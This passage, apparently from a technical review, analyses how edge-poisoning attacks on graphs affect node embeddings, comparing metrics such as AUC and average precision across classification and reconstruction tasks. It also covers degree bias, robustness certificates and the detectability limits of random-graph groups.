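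AUC has the opposite property, because it depends only on the proportion of non-edges that outrank a typical edge. *Rethinking Sampling Strategy in Link Prediction* (2026) approximates AUC as 1 minus the ratio of the true links' average rank to the number of candidate pairs. That number is very large for a large sparse graph. The Facebook graph, for example, has 8,066,507 non-edges and 88,234 edges. If 80,000 non-edges ranked above every true edge, the AUC would still be 0.99, although the list would begin with almost as many wrong pairs as the graph has edges.

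The two main scores also have different chance levels. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on any graph, which is one reason *Synthetic graphs for link prediction benchmarking* (2024) uses AUC. The average precision of random scoring roughly equals the share of edges among the tested pairs, which is 0.011 on the Facebook graph if the test includes every pair.

### Three ways to state a drop

A study can report the absolute drop in a score, the relative drop (the absolute drop divided by the clean score), or the drop as a share of the distance between the clean score and chance. These invented scores are for a classification task with seven equally common labels and for a link-based task:

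| | Classification, micro F1 | Links, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Poisoned graph | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Chance | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Absolute drop | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Relative drop | 15% | 11% |
| Share of the distance to chance | 20% | 22% |

The link-based task looks more fragile by absolute drop and by distance to chance, but classification looks more fragile by relative drop. The relative drop is hard to defend here because AUC can fall by only about half before reaching chance level, while F1 can fall by three quarters.

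The distance to chance is a fairer measure, but it depends on how chance is defined. If the labels were unequal and the most common one covered 30% of the nodes, always guessing it would give a micro F1 of 0.30. Against this baseline, the same fall from 0.60 to 0.51 would be 30% of the distance, and classification would again look like the more fragile task. When the drops are this close, the two tasks can't be ranked reliably without stating the baseline.

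### A scorer that only remembers

The choice between AUC and average precision can matter far more than the choice of baseline. For example, a scorer that has only memorised the poisoned Facebook graph gives 1 to every pair of nodes with an edge in that graph and 0 to every other pair. The experimenter then tests it against the clean graph.

Suppose an attacker adds 17,647 false edges, 20% of the number of true edges. The memoriser gives a score of 1 to every true edge and every false one. The false edges are only 0.22% of the 8.07 million non-edges, so a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen non-edge 99.78% of the time and ties with it the other 0.22%. The AUC is therefore 0.999, even though one in six of the edges that the memoriser reports is false.

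If the attacker instead deletes 20% of the edges, everything that the memoriser reports is true, but it gives the deleted edges the same score as all the non-edges. The AUC is then 0.8 plus half of 0.2, or 0.90. For a graph with M edges and N non-edges, and a budget b, the general formulas are

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{add}}=1-\frac{bM}{2N},\qquad \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{delete}}=1-\frac{b}{2}$$

In a sparse graph M/N is tiny (0.011 for Facebook), so additions barely affect the memoriser's AUC at any realistic budget. Deletions reduce it by the same amount on any graph. The table gives its other scores, with tied pairs in random order:

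| Score of the memoriser | 20% false edges added | 20% of edges deleted |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| Precision over all the edges it reports | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Recall over all the true edges | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Average precision, all pairs | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Average precision, as many non-edges as edges | 0.998 | 0.94 |

After the additions, the memoriser's AUC falls 0.2% of the way to chance, while its average precision over all pairs falls 17% of the way. Both figures use the same ranking and the same poisoned graph.

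A high AUC after random additions is therefore weak evidence of robustness, since a model can achieve it by copying the graph it received, false edges included. An AUC near 1 after deletions is much better evidence, because copying alone gives only 0.90. If an embedding ranks all the surviving edges at the top, its AUC is 0.8 + 0.2q, where q is the probability that a deleted edge outscores a non-edge. An AUC of 0.99 then requires a q of 0.95, so the embedding must be filling in missing edges from the rest of the graph, for example because the two people still share many friends. In effect, q is a link prediction score where the attacker, rather than the experimenter, chooses which edges to withhold. Even at a q of 0.95, the average deleted edge ranks below about 400,000 non-edges.

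This affects how to read the AUCs near 1 that Mara and colleagues report for most methods on this graph after random edits. They tested on 5% of all node pairs. If they sampled those pairs uniformly, edges and non-edges stayed in their natural proportions, so the average precision scores are more informative about additions than the AUCs.

Real embeddings lose some information about the graph. *Information Loss and Disparate Effects in Network Embeddings* (2025) cites theoretical results that any low-dimensional embedding must do so. However, some graphs can be embedded without loss under some ways of scoring pairs of nodes. In *How Low Can You Go?*, Nakis, Holm and colleagues (2025) note that other researchers have found exact low-dimensional embeddings, and prove that even fewer dimensions can be enough.

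A lossy embedding can do worse than the memoriser, because one false edge may pull two neighbourhoods together and raise the scores of many pairs that have no edge in either graph. With 90% false edges, the memoriser's AUC on Facebook would still be 0.995, so the steady losses that Mara and colleagues saw for node2vec, LINE and SDNE as they added edges are signs of real distortion. Losing detail could also help, because a random false edge usually joins two people with no friends in common, and an embedding that can't represent many exceptions may leave it out. An average precision well above 0.83 after 20% additions would be evidence of this.

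### The case against AUC

Researchers criticised AUC for link prediction long before anyone applied it to poisoned graphs. Menand and Seshadhri made the criticism most relevant to embeddings in *Link prediction using low-dimensional node embeddings* (2024). They withheld 20% of the edges of several graphs, trained 128-dimensional embeddings on the rest, and scored pairs by logistic regression on the elementwise product of the vectors. They then compared AUC with a score computed for each node. The model ranks all other nodes except the node's training neighbours. The score is the number of top k nodes joined to it by withheld edges, divided by the smaller of k and its total number of withheld edges, so it lies between 0 and 1.

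The two measures often ranked the methods differently. On a collaboration graph with 235,000 nodes, a factorisation method called BoostNE had an AUC of 0.92, but its average node-by-node score at k = 10 was 0.00 to two decimal places. DeepWalk had a lower AUC, 0.83, but a higher node-by-node score, 0.18. BoostNE would be useless for recommending ten collaborators to each researcher.

But a low node-by-node score does not always mean a bad embedding. Menand and Seshadhri also built an artificial graph of 200 groups of 50 nodes each, in which any two members of a group had a 30% chance of an edge and edges between groups were very rare. Most methods had AUCs of 0.97 or more but node-by-node scores of about 0.25, which they take as proof that the predictions were inaccurate. The edges within a group are random, though, so no method can predict which of them exist. Excluding its training neighbours,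 a node has about 37 other members in its group, and the best strategy is to pick any ten of them. Those ten would include about 10/37, or 27%, of the withheld edges. The best methods scored 0.26, close to this maximum.

Menand and Seshadhri also prove a theorem about embeddings that use dot products. They call a pair of nodes significant if each node accounts for at least a share ε of the other's total score, summed over all nodes in absolute value. If there are at least δn significant pairs among n nodes, the embedding needs a number of dimensions that grows almost in proportion to n. The lower bound in their proof is

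$$\frac{\varepsilon^4\delta^2}{4c^4\log_2^4 n}\,n$$

where c limits how much the lengths of the vectors can differ. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.5 and c = 1, this comes to about a millionth of a dimension for the Facebook graph, so it doesn't show that 128 dimensions are too few there.

Significance is also a stricter requirement than a correct ranking. A typical person in the Facebook graph has 44 friends. If each friend scored 1 and each of the other 3,994 people scored 0.1, the ranking would be perfect, but each friend's score would be only 1/443 of the total. The theorem concerns how sharply the true edges stand out, while AUC, average precision and the node-by-node score depend only on order, so the experiments support the case more strongly than the theorem does.

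The paper states some limits. On a dense graph of drug interactions, the node-by-node scores were comparable to AUC. On protein interaction networks, where neighbours of the same protein seldom bind to each other, many AUCs were already low, and a node-by-node score might add little. Hits@k may be better for finding new edges anywhere in a graph, rather than for a given node.

Later in 2024, Wan, Bi and colleagues compared eight measures in *Quantifying discriminability of evaluation metrics in link prediction for real networks* to find which most reliably detects a real difference in performance. They withheld a tenth of the edges for testing, randomly discarded varying shares of the training edges, and checked how often each measure gave the higher score to the model with more training data. Over 131 networks and 20 algorithms, AUC and a related score called the H-measure did best. The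 area under the precision–recall curve, which is close to average precision, was in the third of four tiers, and plain precision was in the last.

These results are compatible with the criticism. A measure can reliably detect a difference without being useful, and an average over millions of comparisons will be steady even if most of them are easy. Wan and colleagues discarded random training edges, which is the same as a random deletion attack, so their results are good evidence that AUC is sensitive to deletions. They did not test the addition of false edges, the case in which the memoriser's AUC fails.

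### What sampled non-edges do to the scores

Scoring every non-edge takes a lot of computation, so many experimenters score a random sample, often with as many non-edges as there are test edges. On average, sampling leaves AUC unchanged, because the sample contains the same proportion of high-scoring non-edges as the whole, but it inflates precision. In the Facebook example with 20% additions, a sample of 88,234 non-edges would contain only about 193 of the 17,647 false edges. The memoriser's average precision would rise from 0.83 to 0.998, so switching from AUC to average precision would reveal almost none of the damage.

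The same sampling may explain why the area under the precision–recall curve is nearly as high as AUC in Menand and Seshadhri's tables (0.93 for BoostNE on the collaboration graph). They conclude that precision–recall curves share AUC's problem, but they tested equal numbers of edges and non-edges, which removes the imbalance that makes those curves useful.

*Concorde* (2026), which presents a link prediction method, avoids this by ranking the test edges against every non-edge and reporting average precision. It also shuffles the pairs before sorting, so that pairs with equal scores are in random order. This matters a great deal for the memoriser, which assigns only two scores. If the program listed the true edges first and kept tied pairs in their original order, the memoriser's average precision would be a perfect 1 after either attack.

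Random non-edges also differ from edges in the degrees of their nodes, regardless of how close those nodes are. A node with 40 edges is 40 times as likely to be at the end of a randomly chosen edge as a node with one, but both are about equally likely to be in a random non-edge. In *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task*, Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a scorer that uses only degree, multiplying the degrees of the two nodes. Over 90 graphs, it had an average AUC of 0.83 and ranked 13th out of 26 methods, ahead of DeepWalk and node2vec. When they drew nodes for the non-edges in proportion to degree, its AUC fell to 0.54 and it came last, while node2vec rose from 17th to 5th.

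They also derive the AUC of this scorer for graphs in which the logarithm of the degree follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Their integral simplifies to Φ(σ), the probability that a standard normal variable is below σ. The AUC is 0.5 when all nodes have the same degree (σ = 0) and rises to 0.84 at σ = 1.

The effect can be even larger. In *Quantum-Classical Link Prediction on Dark Web Hyperlink Graphs* (2026), a degree-based scorer had an AUC of 0.976 against random non-edges and 0.550 against non-edges with matching degrees. Two other kinds of non-edge, which the experimenters had designed to be hard, raised its AUC slightly in an initial test.

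Degree bias could make a poisoned embedding look less damaged than it is. Adding 20% random edges to the Facebook graph gives each person about nine new links on average, so people with hundreds of friends still stand out. An embedding that retained only the difference between hubs and ordinary nodes might therefore still have a fairly high AUC against random non-edges. Choosing non-edges whose nodes have similar degrees to those in the true edges would reveal the loss. Sampling pairs uniformly, which helps with average precision, does not correct this bias.

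EdgeBank, an existing baseline for graphs that change over time, memorises links and predicts that they will occur again. *Back to All-Entity Ranking* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which EdgeBank performed strongly when tested against random non-edges.

### Guarantees instead of measurements

All these scores measure the damage from particular attacks. A better attack might do more, so the scores are only a lower bound on the worst possible damage. A robustness certificate gives an upper bound by proving that no set of edits within a stated budget can change a given prediction.

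Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, obtain such a proof by voting. They divide the edges of the training graph into k groups, using a fixed rule based on the features of the two nodes, and train a separate graph neural network on each group. The networks then vote on the label of each node. Adding or deleting one edge affects one group and so can change at most one vote. (Rewiring can change two, because the old edge and the new one may belong to different groups.)

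Suppose 500 of 800 networks vote for chess and 300 for rowing. Each changed edge can at worst move one vote from chess to rowing, so chess still wins after any 99 changes. After 100, the vote could be tied, and the tie-breaking rule would decide the result. The usual summary measure is certified accuracy, the share of test nodes whose predictions are correct and provably cannot be altered by a given number of edge changes.

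More groups allow larger guarantees but leave each network with fewer edges. On the citation graph Cora-ML, hardly any edges remained within a group when there were more than 50 groups. Gosch and colleagues therefore use each network's confident predictions to add artificial edges between nodes with the same predicted label, then train a second network on the denser graph. This restored accuracy on the clean graph to around 70–80% in most cases, but it relies on homophily. They also compare each certificate with a model that ignores edges, which no edge attack can affect. A structure certificate is useful only when its certified accuracy is higher than that model's accuracy.

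This certificate covers only node classification. Gosch and colleagues review other poisoning certificates from 2025 and 2026 but mention none for link prediction. The partitioning certificate closest to theirs, from 2025, also concerns classification, and they found its guarantees against edge changes weaker than what a model without edges achieves. The nearest thing to a link-based certificate is in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023), which covers poisoning of recommender systems. These systems predict links between users and items, but the certificate assumes an attacker who injects new nodes instead of editing edges between existing ones.

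The voting argument doesn't depend on node labels, so the same proof would cover a yes-or-no prediction for a single pair of nodes if the networks voted on whether the pair has an edge. It would not directly bound AUC or average precision, which depend on the ranking of many pairs. Sparsity would probably be a greater obstacle for link prediction than for classification, because a link predictor has to learn from the edges that the method divides into groups. Gosch and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for a way to add their artificial edges, and report that modern link prediction methods struggle with so few edges per group.

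## Classification against reconstruction: the main experiment

Mara and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two tasks. They poisoned four graphs with heuristic attacks, embedded them with nine methods, and scored the embeddings on node classification or network reconstruction. Performance dropped more on classification, but they used different graphs and metrics for the two tasks, so the gap may not come from the tasks themselves.

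### Graphs, methods and protocols

The nine methods are DeepWalk, node2vec, LINE, VERSE, GraRep, HOPE, NetMF, M-NMF and SDNE. An earlier version of the paper also included PRUNE. All nine learn from edges alone, without labels. Mara and colleagues gave every embedding 128 dimensions and kept each method's default settings, because they had previously found that tuning brings only marginal gains.

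They used two graphs for each task. The last column shows how many edges an attacker can delete before the graph must fall apart:

| Graph | Task | Nodes | Edges | Mean degree | Mean degree after 90% deletions | Most deletions without disconnecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | Classification | 2,110 | 3,668 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 43% |
| Cora | Classification | 2,485 | 5,069 | 4.1 | 0.4 | 51% |
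| PolBlogs | Reconstruction | 1,222 | 16,714 | 27.4 | 2.7 | 93% |
| Facebook | Reconstruction | 4,039 | 88,234 | 43.7 | 4.4 | 95% |

The two protocols share their first two steps:

| Step | Node classification | Network reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Poison | Edit the clean graph with one attack at one budget | The same |
| 2. Embed | Learn a vector for every node from the poisoned graph | The same |
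| 3. Prepare examples | Pair each node's vector with its true label | Multiply two nodes' vectors coordinate by coordinate, and note whether the pair has an edge in the poisoned graph |
| 4. Train | Fit one logistic regression model per label on 10%, 50% or 90% of the nodes | Fit one logistic regression model to tell edges from non-edges |
| 5. Test | Predict the labels of the other nodes | Score 5% of all node pairs, and check them against the clean graph |
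| 6. Report | Micro and macro F1 | AUC and average precision |

Mara and colleagues repeated step 4 with three random choices of training nodes, and repeated the whole process three times for every attack that involves chance.

For random edits, they added or deleted 10% to 90% of the edges, in steps of 10%. With three repetitions and nine methods, these 18 budgets gave 486 embeddings per graph. To compare attacks, they fixed the budget at 20%.

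### Random edits and classification

On Citeseer, deletions lowered micro F1 steadily until it collapsed at 90%. Additions did more harm than deletions up to about 20% of the edges. Their effect began to level off at around 40%, and at larger budgets deletions did more harm. Results were similar on Cora and for macro F1. Additions affected NetMF and M-NMF slightly less than they affected the other methods, while deletions affected all nine about equally.

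Mara and colleagues attribute the crossover to an asymmetry in the budget, since deleting 90% of the edges leaves far less to learn from than adding 90% does. Arithmetic supports this explanation. After additions at budget b, true edges make up 1/(1 + b) of the graph, so the first 10% of additions lowers their share from 100% to 91%, but the step from 80% to 90% lowers it only from 56% to 53%. With deletions, each step removes a larger fraction of the remaining edges, rising from a tenth in the first 10% step to half in the step from 80% to 90%.

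The collapse at 90% also has a simple explanation. Citeseer would have 367 edges left, which can connect at most 734 of its 2,110 papers. At least 65% of the papers would have no edges, so their vectors could contain no information about their labels. Mara and colleagues let deletions disconnect the graph in this experiment. They must also have suspended their rule against deleting a node's last edge, because that rule would have capped deletions on Citeseer at 71%.

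### Random edits and reconstruction

On Facebook, most methods kept an AUC close to 1 over a wide range of budgets. The AUC of node2vec, LINE and SDNE fell steadily as more false edges were added, and that of HOPE fell markedly once deletions reached 60%. Results on PolBlogs were similar.

The results for deletions are more impressive than those for additions, because memorising the poisoned graph would give an AUC of only 0.75 after 50% deletions and 0.55 after 90%, but close to 1 after any of the additions.

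Mara and colleagues suggest that negative sampling, the use of random nodes as counterexamples, explains why the three methods suffered from additions. A false edge adds a wrong example and, they suggest, also removes a potentially informative counterexample.

The second half of this is doubtful. Adding 20% more edges to the Facebook graph removes 0.22% of its non-edges, and adding 90% removes 1%. Since the additions are random, the remaining non-edges are just as informative as the lost ones. Standard implementations of node2vec and LINE also draw random nodes as counterexamples without checking whether they are neighbours, so a false edge need not remove any counterexamples.

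Negative sampling could still matter in some other way. In this study DeepWalk used hierarchical softmax instead, and it did not show the same decline. With node2vec's usual settings (p = q = 1), the two methods take the same kind of walk, so this difference in training is an obvious candidate explanation. But NetMF also held up, and it factorises the matrix that DeepWalk with negative sampling approximates. This suggests that the cause is how the methods fit the objective rather than the objective itself. For example, NetMF keeps only the strongest patterns in its matrix, which may filter out scattered false edges. Training one method with each technique on the same poisoned graph would settle this, but nobody has done it.

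Low density alone can't fully explain HOPE's decline, from which Mara and colleagues conclude that the method is less suited to very sparse graphs. After 60% deletions, the mean degree is 17.5 for Facebook and 10.9 for PolBlogs. Both are well above that of the clean Citeseer graph, where HOPE's classification scores fell under deletion much as the other methods' did.

### Choosing the edges at a budget of 20%

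On Citeseer, adding edges harmed classification more than deleting them for every method. The most damaging deletions removed edges between high-degree and low-degree nodes. The most damaging additions were those that joined nodes with different labels and those chosen by the degree rule. Knowing every label gave the attacker no significant advantage over using degrees.

For reconstruction, unlike classification, deletions did slightly more damage than additions. This is expected, since AUC is more sensitive to deletions. The most effective attack deleted the edges whose endpoints had the largest sum of degrees, probably because degree alone separates edges from random non-edges rather well, and removing edges between hubs weakens that signal.

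Rewiring did the most damage to classification, but the comparison favours it because each rewired edge alters two node pairs. DICE allows a fairer comparison because each of its changes alters only one pair, and it still did more damage than pure additions or pure deletions based on labels. Diminishing returns may explain why a mixture works better, if the first 10% of additions does more than half the harm of 20%. For reconstruction, rewiring, adding and deleting edges had similar effects, whether measured by AUC or average precision.

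Mara and colleagues also measured how much it matters whether an attack may disconnect the graph. These are the averages of micro F1 over methods and graphs, with standard deviations:

| Attack | Graph stays connected | Graph may disconnect |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.651 ± 0.166 | 0.612 ± 0.161 |
| Degree-based | 0.637 ± 0.163 | 0.606 ± 0.164 |

Allowing disconnection lowered F1 by 0.039 for random attacks and 0.031 for degree-based ones, or about 5% of the score. The large standard deviations measure the spread between methods, graphs and runs, not the uncertainty of these differences. The effect could still be reliable if disconnection lowered F1 slightly for nearly every method.

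It makes sense that disconnection should matter. If a few papers split off from the rest of a citation graph, an embedding can still place them close to one another, but no path of edges connects them to other papers in the same field. Their position relative to those other papers is then largely arbitrary, and a classifier trained on those papers may misclassify the whole group.

The choice of edges mattered less. Choosing by degree instead of at random lowered F1 by only 0.014 when the graph had to stay connected, and by 0.006 when it didn't. Mara and colleagues write in their abstract that attacks based on degree and labels are "on average the most damaging", but in their conclusion they report no significant differences among the heuristics. Both statements can be true if the differences between the averages are too small to distinguish from chance. If so, an attacker should expect to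 gain little by choosing one heuristic over another, and the abstract's ranking deserves less weight than its wording suggests.

Mara and colleagues did not repeat the four deletion attacks that work down a sorted list. Each of these attacks always produces the same poisoned graph, but *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings* (2026) points out that repeated runs of one algorithm can produce different embeddings of the same graph, even with identical settings. A single run therefore can't separate the effect of such an attack from that of an unlucky embedding.

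### Is it the task or the graph?

Both classification graphs are sparse and both reconstruction graphs are dense, so the design confounds task with density. The graphs' other basic properties don't differ consistently between the tasks. The two classification graphs fall between PolBlogs and Facebook in both size and assortativity (0.01 and −0.07, against −0.22 for PolBlogs and 0.06 for Facebook).

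The Facebook graph is much denser than Cora. Even after the largest deletion in the reconstruction experiment, which removed 90% of its edges, its mean degree was 4.4, slightly higher than Cora's before any attack in the classification experiment. The surviving Facebook edges may also be easier to work with, since they are a random sample from a graph where friends tend to share many other friends.

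Density matters for additions too. A budget of 20% gives each Citeseer paper 0.7 false edges on average. A paper with one true edge has about a 50% chance of getting at least one false edge, and a paper with two has a 15% chance of getting at least two. On Facebook, a person with the average 44 true edges gets about nine false ones, which have practically no chance of outnumbering the true ones. A method that pools information from a node's neighbours will therefore misplace many more nodes on Citeseer, even though one in six edges is false on both graphs.

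Results from other experiments suggest that density does not explain the whole gap. When Zügner and Günnemann classified the blogs in PolBlogs, DICE raised DeepWalk's error by more percentage points than on either citation graph, and the edges that Bojchevski and Günnemann added to PolBlogs also heavily damaged classification. So a dense graph does not protect classification from well-chosen edits. These results do not show whether it protects classification from random edits, which make up half of the evidence in the main experiment.

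Mara and colleagues could have separated the two factors with little extra work. Reconstruction needs no labels, so they could have scored it on Citeseer and Cora with the embeddings they had already trained. Their paper lists no labels for PolBlogs, but the other two experiments show that it has them. Deletions would probably have hurt reconstruction more on the citation graphs, because sparse graphs contain less evidence about a missing edge. Additions would hardly have lowered the AUC if the embeddings came close to memorising the graph, since Citeseer has about 600 non-edges for every edge.

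### What else differs between the two halves

Classification and reconstruction are scored with different metrics. For the random edits, Mara and colleagues report average precision, which reflects false edges better than AUC does. But points of average precision cannot be converted into points of F1, so the finding that classification "suffers more" is safest where the difference is large, as in the collapse under heavy deletion.

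The two scorers also had very different amounts of training data. With 10% of the Citeseer papers labeled, the classification scorer had 211 examples for fitting six models of 128 weights each. The reconstruction scorer had a single set of 128 weights and could draw on up to 88,234 true edges on Facebook. With that many examples, a scorer can average out random errors in both the vectors and its own labels. Some of the fragility of classification may therefore come from a shortage of labels, and more labels could reduce it without any change to the embedding.

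Reconstruction scores varied much less than classification scores, but most of the variation in classification came from the runs with 10% of the labels, and reconstruction had no equivalent condition.

Another gap is that the experiment tests only one embedding size, 128 dimensions, which is large for the 1,222 blogs of PolBlogs. Goyal and Ferrara observed that more dimensions can improve reconstruction. An embedding with 16 dimensions would have less room to store individual edges, so its reconstruction scores might start lower and might also react differently to poisoning.

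The attacks also differed slightly between the tasks, because the reconstruction graphs had no labels and the three label-based attacks could apply only to classification. This probably made little difference, as those attacks were no stronger than the others. The lack of optimised attacks matters more, since Bojchevski and Günnemann's optimised deletions harmed DeepWalk's classification several times as much as a centrality rule did. Reconstruction scores that stay near 1 under simple rules don't show how an embedding would respond to edges chosen to hurt reconstruction.

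### Why the result does not settle link prediction

Robustness in reconstruction does not imply robustness in link prediction, even though both tasks use the same kind of scorer. In *Topology-induced Operators Reveal Complementary Graph Representations without Training* (2026), each method embeds the full graph for reconstruction but only the observed part for link prediction, so an embedding that merely stores edges can do well only at reconstruction.

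The deletion experiments partly test link prediction. After random deletion of half the edges, half of the true edges in the reconstruction test are absent from the training graph, much as in Grover and Leskovec's link prediction test. Even if every surviving edge ranked above every non-edge, an overall AUC of 0.98 would imply an AUC on the deleted edges of at least 0.96 at b = 0.5 and about 0.978 at b = 0.9. The methods whose AUC stayed near 1 under heavy deletion on Facebook must have predicted missing links well, at least against random non-edges, which are easy to distinguish from true edges.

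That is decent evidence that link prediction on a dense social network can withstand the random loss of edges. It gives no such evidence about false edges, because after additions every true edge is still in the graph that the method embeds, so the reconstruction test contains no missing links to predict. A link prediction experiment would withhold some true edges, add false ones to the rest, and test whether the method can predict the withheld edges from the altered graph. False edges would also make up a larger share of that graph. If the experimenter withholds half the edges and the attacker then adds false edges amounting to 20% of the original graph, two in seven of the edges that the method embeds are false, compared with one in six in reconstruction.

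### Later evidence and reuse of the code

Research since 2022 has checked parts of the result. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) tested many kinds of model on graphs with missing edges and found that DeepWalk and node2vec lost 9.63 and 9.84 points on average. This confirms that deletion hurts classification with two of the nine methods, but the test added no edges, and the paper gives no matching figure for reconstruction. *Robustness of shallow graph embedding methods for community detection* (2024) removed nodes and measured the effect on a related task, finding groups of densely connected nodes. It cautions that independent edge removal or spurious edges may affect embeddings differently, so its results don't transfer directly.

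*Spectral Embeddings Leak Graph Topology* (2026), a newer experiment, found the opposite order. It added noise to embeddings built from a graph's eigenvectors. Doubling the noise left one classifier's score almost unchanged (94.4% before, 94.7% after). More noise lowered the score of a reconstruction method called AFR from 74.3% to 69.1%, and that of a graph autoencoder from 69.2% to 58.3%. The classifiers also had node features, which let them compensate for poor structural information, whereas recovering links depends more directly on the structure. The experiment does not replicate the main one, because it added noise to the vectors and not to the edges. It does show that the order of the tasks can depend on what other information the classifier has. All nine methods in the main experiment worked without node features, so their classifiers could not compensate in this way.

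The same paper compared ways of dividing Citeseer into fragments. One model's classification score fell from 89.3% to 62.4% when fragments that follow the graph's clusters replaced fragments that contain each node's surroundings. Yet the cluster-based fragments gave the best results for link prediction. Losing one kind of structure therefore affected the two tasks in opposite ways on the same graph.

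There is little sign that anyone has rerun the main experiment. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists no stars, forks or issues for its code, and no changes for more than three years. People can use code without leaving such traces, but this code is awkward to run because it requires Python 2.7, each of the nine methods has to be installed separately, and the user has to edit a configuration file for every attack and random seed.

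Mara and colleagues built the robustness code on EvalNE, their toolbox for evaluating embeddings, and planned to merge it into the main version later. EvalNE's *Release Log* ends with version 0.4.0, dated July 2022, and contains no mention of poisoning attacks. The robustness code comes with four configuration files, for random and adversarial attacks on classification and on reconstruction. EvalNE can already evaluate link prediction, so adding the missing link prediction test would mostly require a fifth file and a decision about whether to withhold the test edges before or after the attack.

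## What node classification needs from the graph

A classifier that uses only embeddings can predict a label only if the label follows some pattern in the edges. Usually, nodes form groups whose members have similar connections, and most members of a group share a label. The chess players in the six-person example are such a group. If the labels instead recorded who is left-handed, the embedding would probably be useless for predicting them, so poisoning could hardly lower the classifier's accuracy.

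One graph can contain several groupings, and the labels may match only one of them. In *Phase transitions in semisupervised clustering of sparse networks*, Zhang, Moore and Zdeborová (2014) tried to recover the political leanings in PolBlogs with an algorithm that fits a two-group model to the links. Without labels, the algorithm often separated well-connected blogs from poorly connected ones instead of liberals from conservatives. Once the researchers gave it enough of the labels, it found the political division.

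When the labels do follow the groups, the effect of an edge on classification depends mainly on which groups it joins. A false edge between a chess player and a rower makes the two groups harder for the classifier to tell apart. In a larger club, where not all the chess players know each other, a false edge between two of them brings their vectors closer. This may even help the classifier, although the false edge is still an error for anyone who wants to reconstruct the graph.

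### A vote among neighbours

The simplest classifier gives each node the most common label among its neighbours. Suppose there are two labels, and let a node's lead be the number of neighbours that share its label minus the number that don't. Deleting an edge to a neighbour with the same label or adding an edge to a node with the other label lowers the lead by one.

A paper with 3 neighbours, two of which share its label, has a lead of 1, so one change produces a tie and two changes flip the vote. A paper with 40 neighbours in about the same proportions (27 to 13) has a lead of 14, so flipping its vote takes 15 changes.

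Random errors also do more harm to nodes with few neighbours. Suppose noise in the graph lowers the chance that a neighbour shares a node's label from 80% to 70%. The accuracy of the vote then falls from 89.6% to 78.4% for a node with 3 neighbours, but only from almost 100% to 99.6% for a node with 40.

This may be why cutting edges between high-degree and low-degree nodes damaged classification more than the other deletion rules that Mara and colleagues compared. An embedding also draws on nodes beyond the direct neighbours, so a low-degree node is somewhat less exposed than it would be if only its neighbours voted. But all of that information reaches the node through the same few edges.

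### How many edits hide the groups

The vote concerns one node at a time, but a random graph with two groups shows how much poisoning would hide the groups altogether. Suppose a very large graph has n nodes, half in each group. Two nodes are connected with probability $c_{\rm in}/n$ if they are in the same group and $c_{\rm out}/n$ if they are in different groups. With $c_{\rm in}=7$ and $c_{\rm out}=1$, a node has on average 3.5 neighbours in its own group and 0.5 in the other. The mean degree c is 4, and 88% of the edges are within a group.

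Decelle, Krzakala and colleagues (2011), in *Phase transition in the detection of modules in sparse networks*, used methods from statistical physics to find out when an algorithm that sees only the edges can recover the groups better than by guessing. For two equal groups, the condition is

$$|c_{\rm in}-c_{\rm out}|>2\sqrt{c}$$

In the example, the left side is 6 and the right side is 4, so the groups are detectable. Zhang and colleagues note that other researchers later proved the two-group result. Below the limit, no algorithm can label the nodes better than chance, or even reliably tell the graph from one with no groups.

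The average lead in the vote is half of $c_{\rm in}-c_{\rm out}$, which is 3 in the example. The lead varies from node to node with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{c}$, or 2. Dividing the detectability condition by two shows that the groups are detectable as long as the average lead is larger than the standard deviation of the lead.

Each attack brings the two numbers together in its own way:

| Attack | Budget at the limit | Mean degree | Average lead | Standard deviation of the lead | Edges within a group |
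|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| Random additions | 125% | 9.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 67% |
| Random deletions | 56% | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 88% |
| Additions between groups only | 20% | 4.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 73% |
| DICE | 25% | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 75% |

Random additions give each node, on average, the same number of new neighbours in both groups, so the average lead stays at 3 while its standard deviation grows. Random deletions leave the proportions of edges within and between groups unchanged, but reduce the lead faster than its standard deviation. Adding edges between the groups lowers the lead directly, as does DICE, which keeps the mean degree constant by adding as many edges as it deletes.

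Knowing the groups makes additions about six times as efficient here (20% against 125%), yet Mara and colleagues found that label-based additions were not significantly stronger than other heuristics. The number of labels may explain much of the difference. Half of all random additions fall within a group when there are two equal groups, but only a sixth do when there are six, so random additions are then already close to label-based ones. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) reports that 73.6% of Citeseer's edges join papers with the same label. In a random graph with six equal groups and Citeseer's mean degree and share of same-label edges, the limit is 62% for random additions and 33% for additions between groups.

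In Mara and colleagues' experiment, DICE did more damage than either of its halves alone. The example does not reproduce this result. Its limit would be 35% if an attacker only deleted edges within groups, which places DICE between its two halves.

Because the condition uses an absolute value, the groups can become detectable again if the attacker keeps adding edges between them. They remain hidden until the additions reach 155% of the original edges. By that point, most edges run between the groups, so an algorithm can identify a node's group as the one containing the fewest of its neighbours. Under DICE, the groups are undetectable at budgets between 25% and 125%.

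### What the example leaves out

The limit is exact only for very large graphs. On a graph of two thousand nodes, detection would get worse gradually around it. For more than four groups with more edges inside than between, the limit marks where efficient algorithms start to work. Decelle and colleagues found a narrow range just below it where the groups are detectable in principle, but probably not by any efficient method.

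The biggest difference from node classification is that the algorithm is given no labels. A classifier that is given the true labels of all a node's neighbours can assign the majority label, breaking ties at random. It is right for 94% of nodes in the clean example and still for 83% or 84% at each of the four limits in the table, where an algorithm without labels could do no better than random guessing.

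Real citation graphs also contain many triangles, hubs and groups of unequal size, which the random graph lacks. The random-graph version of Citeseer has a limit of 38% for random deletions and 62% for random additions, but classification scores on the real graph did not drop suddenly at either level. The example is therefore more useful for explaining why some edits do more harm than others than for predicting when classification will fail.

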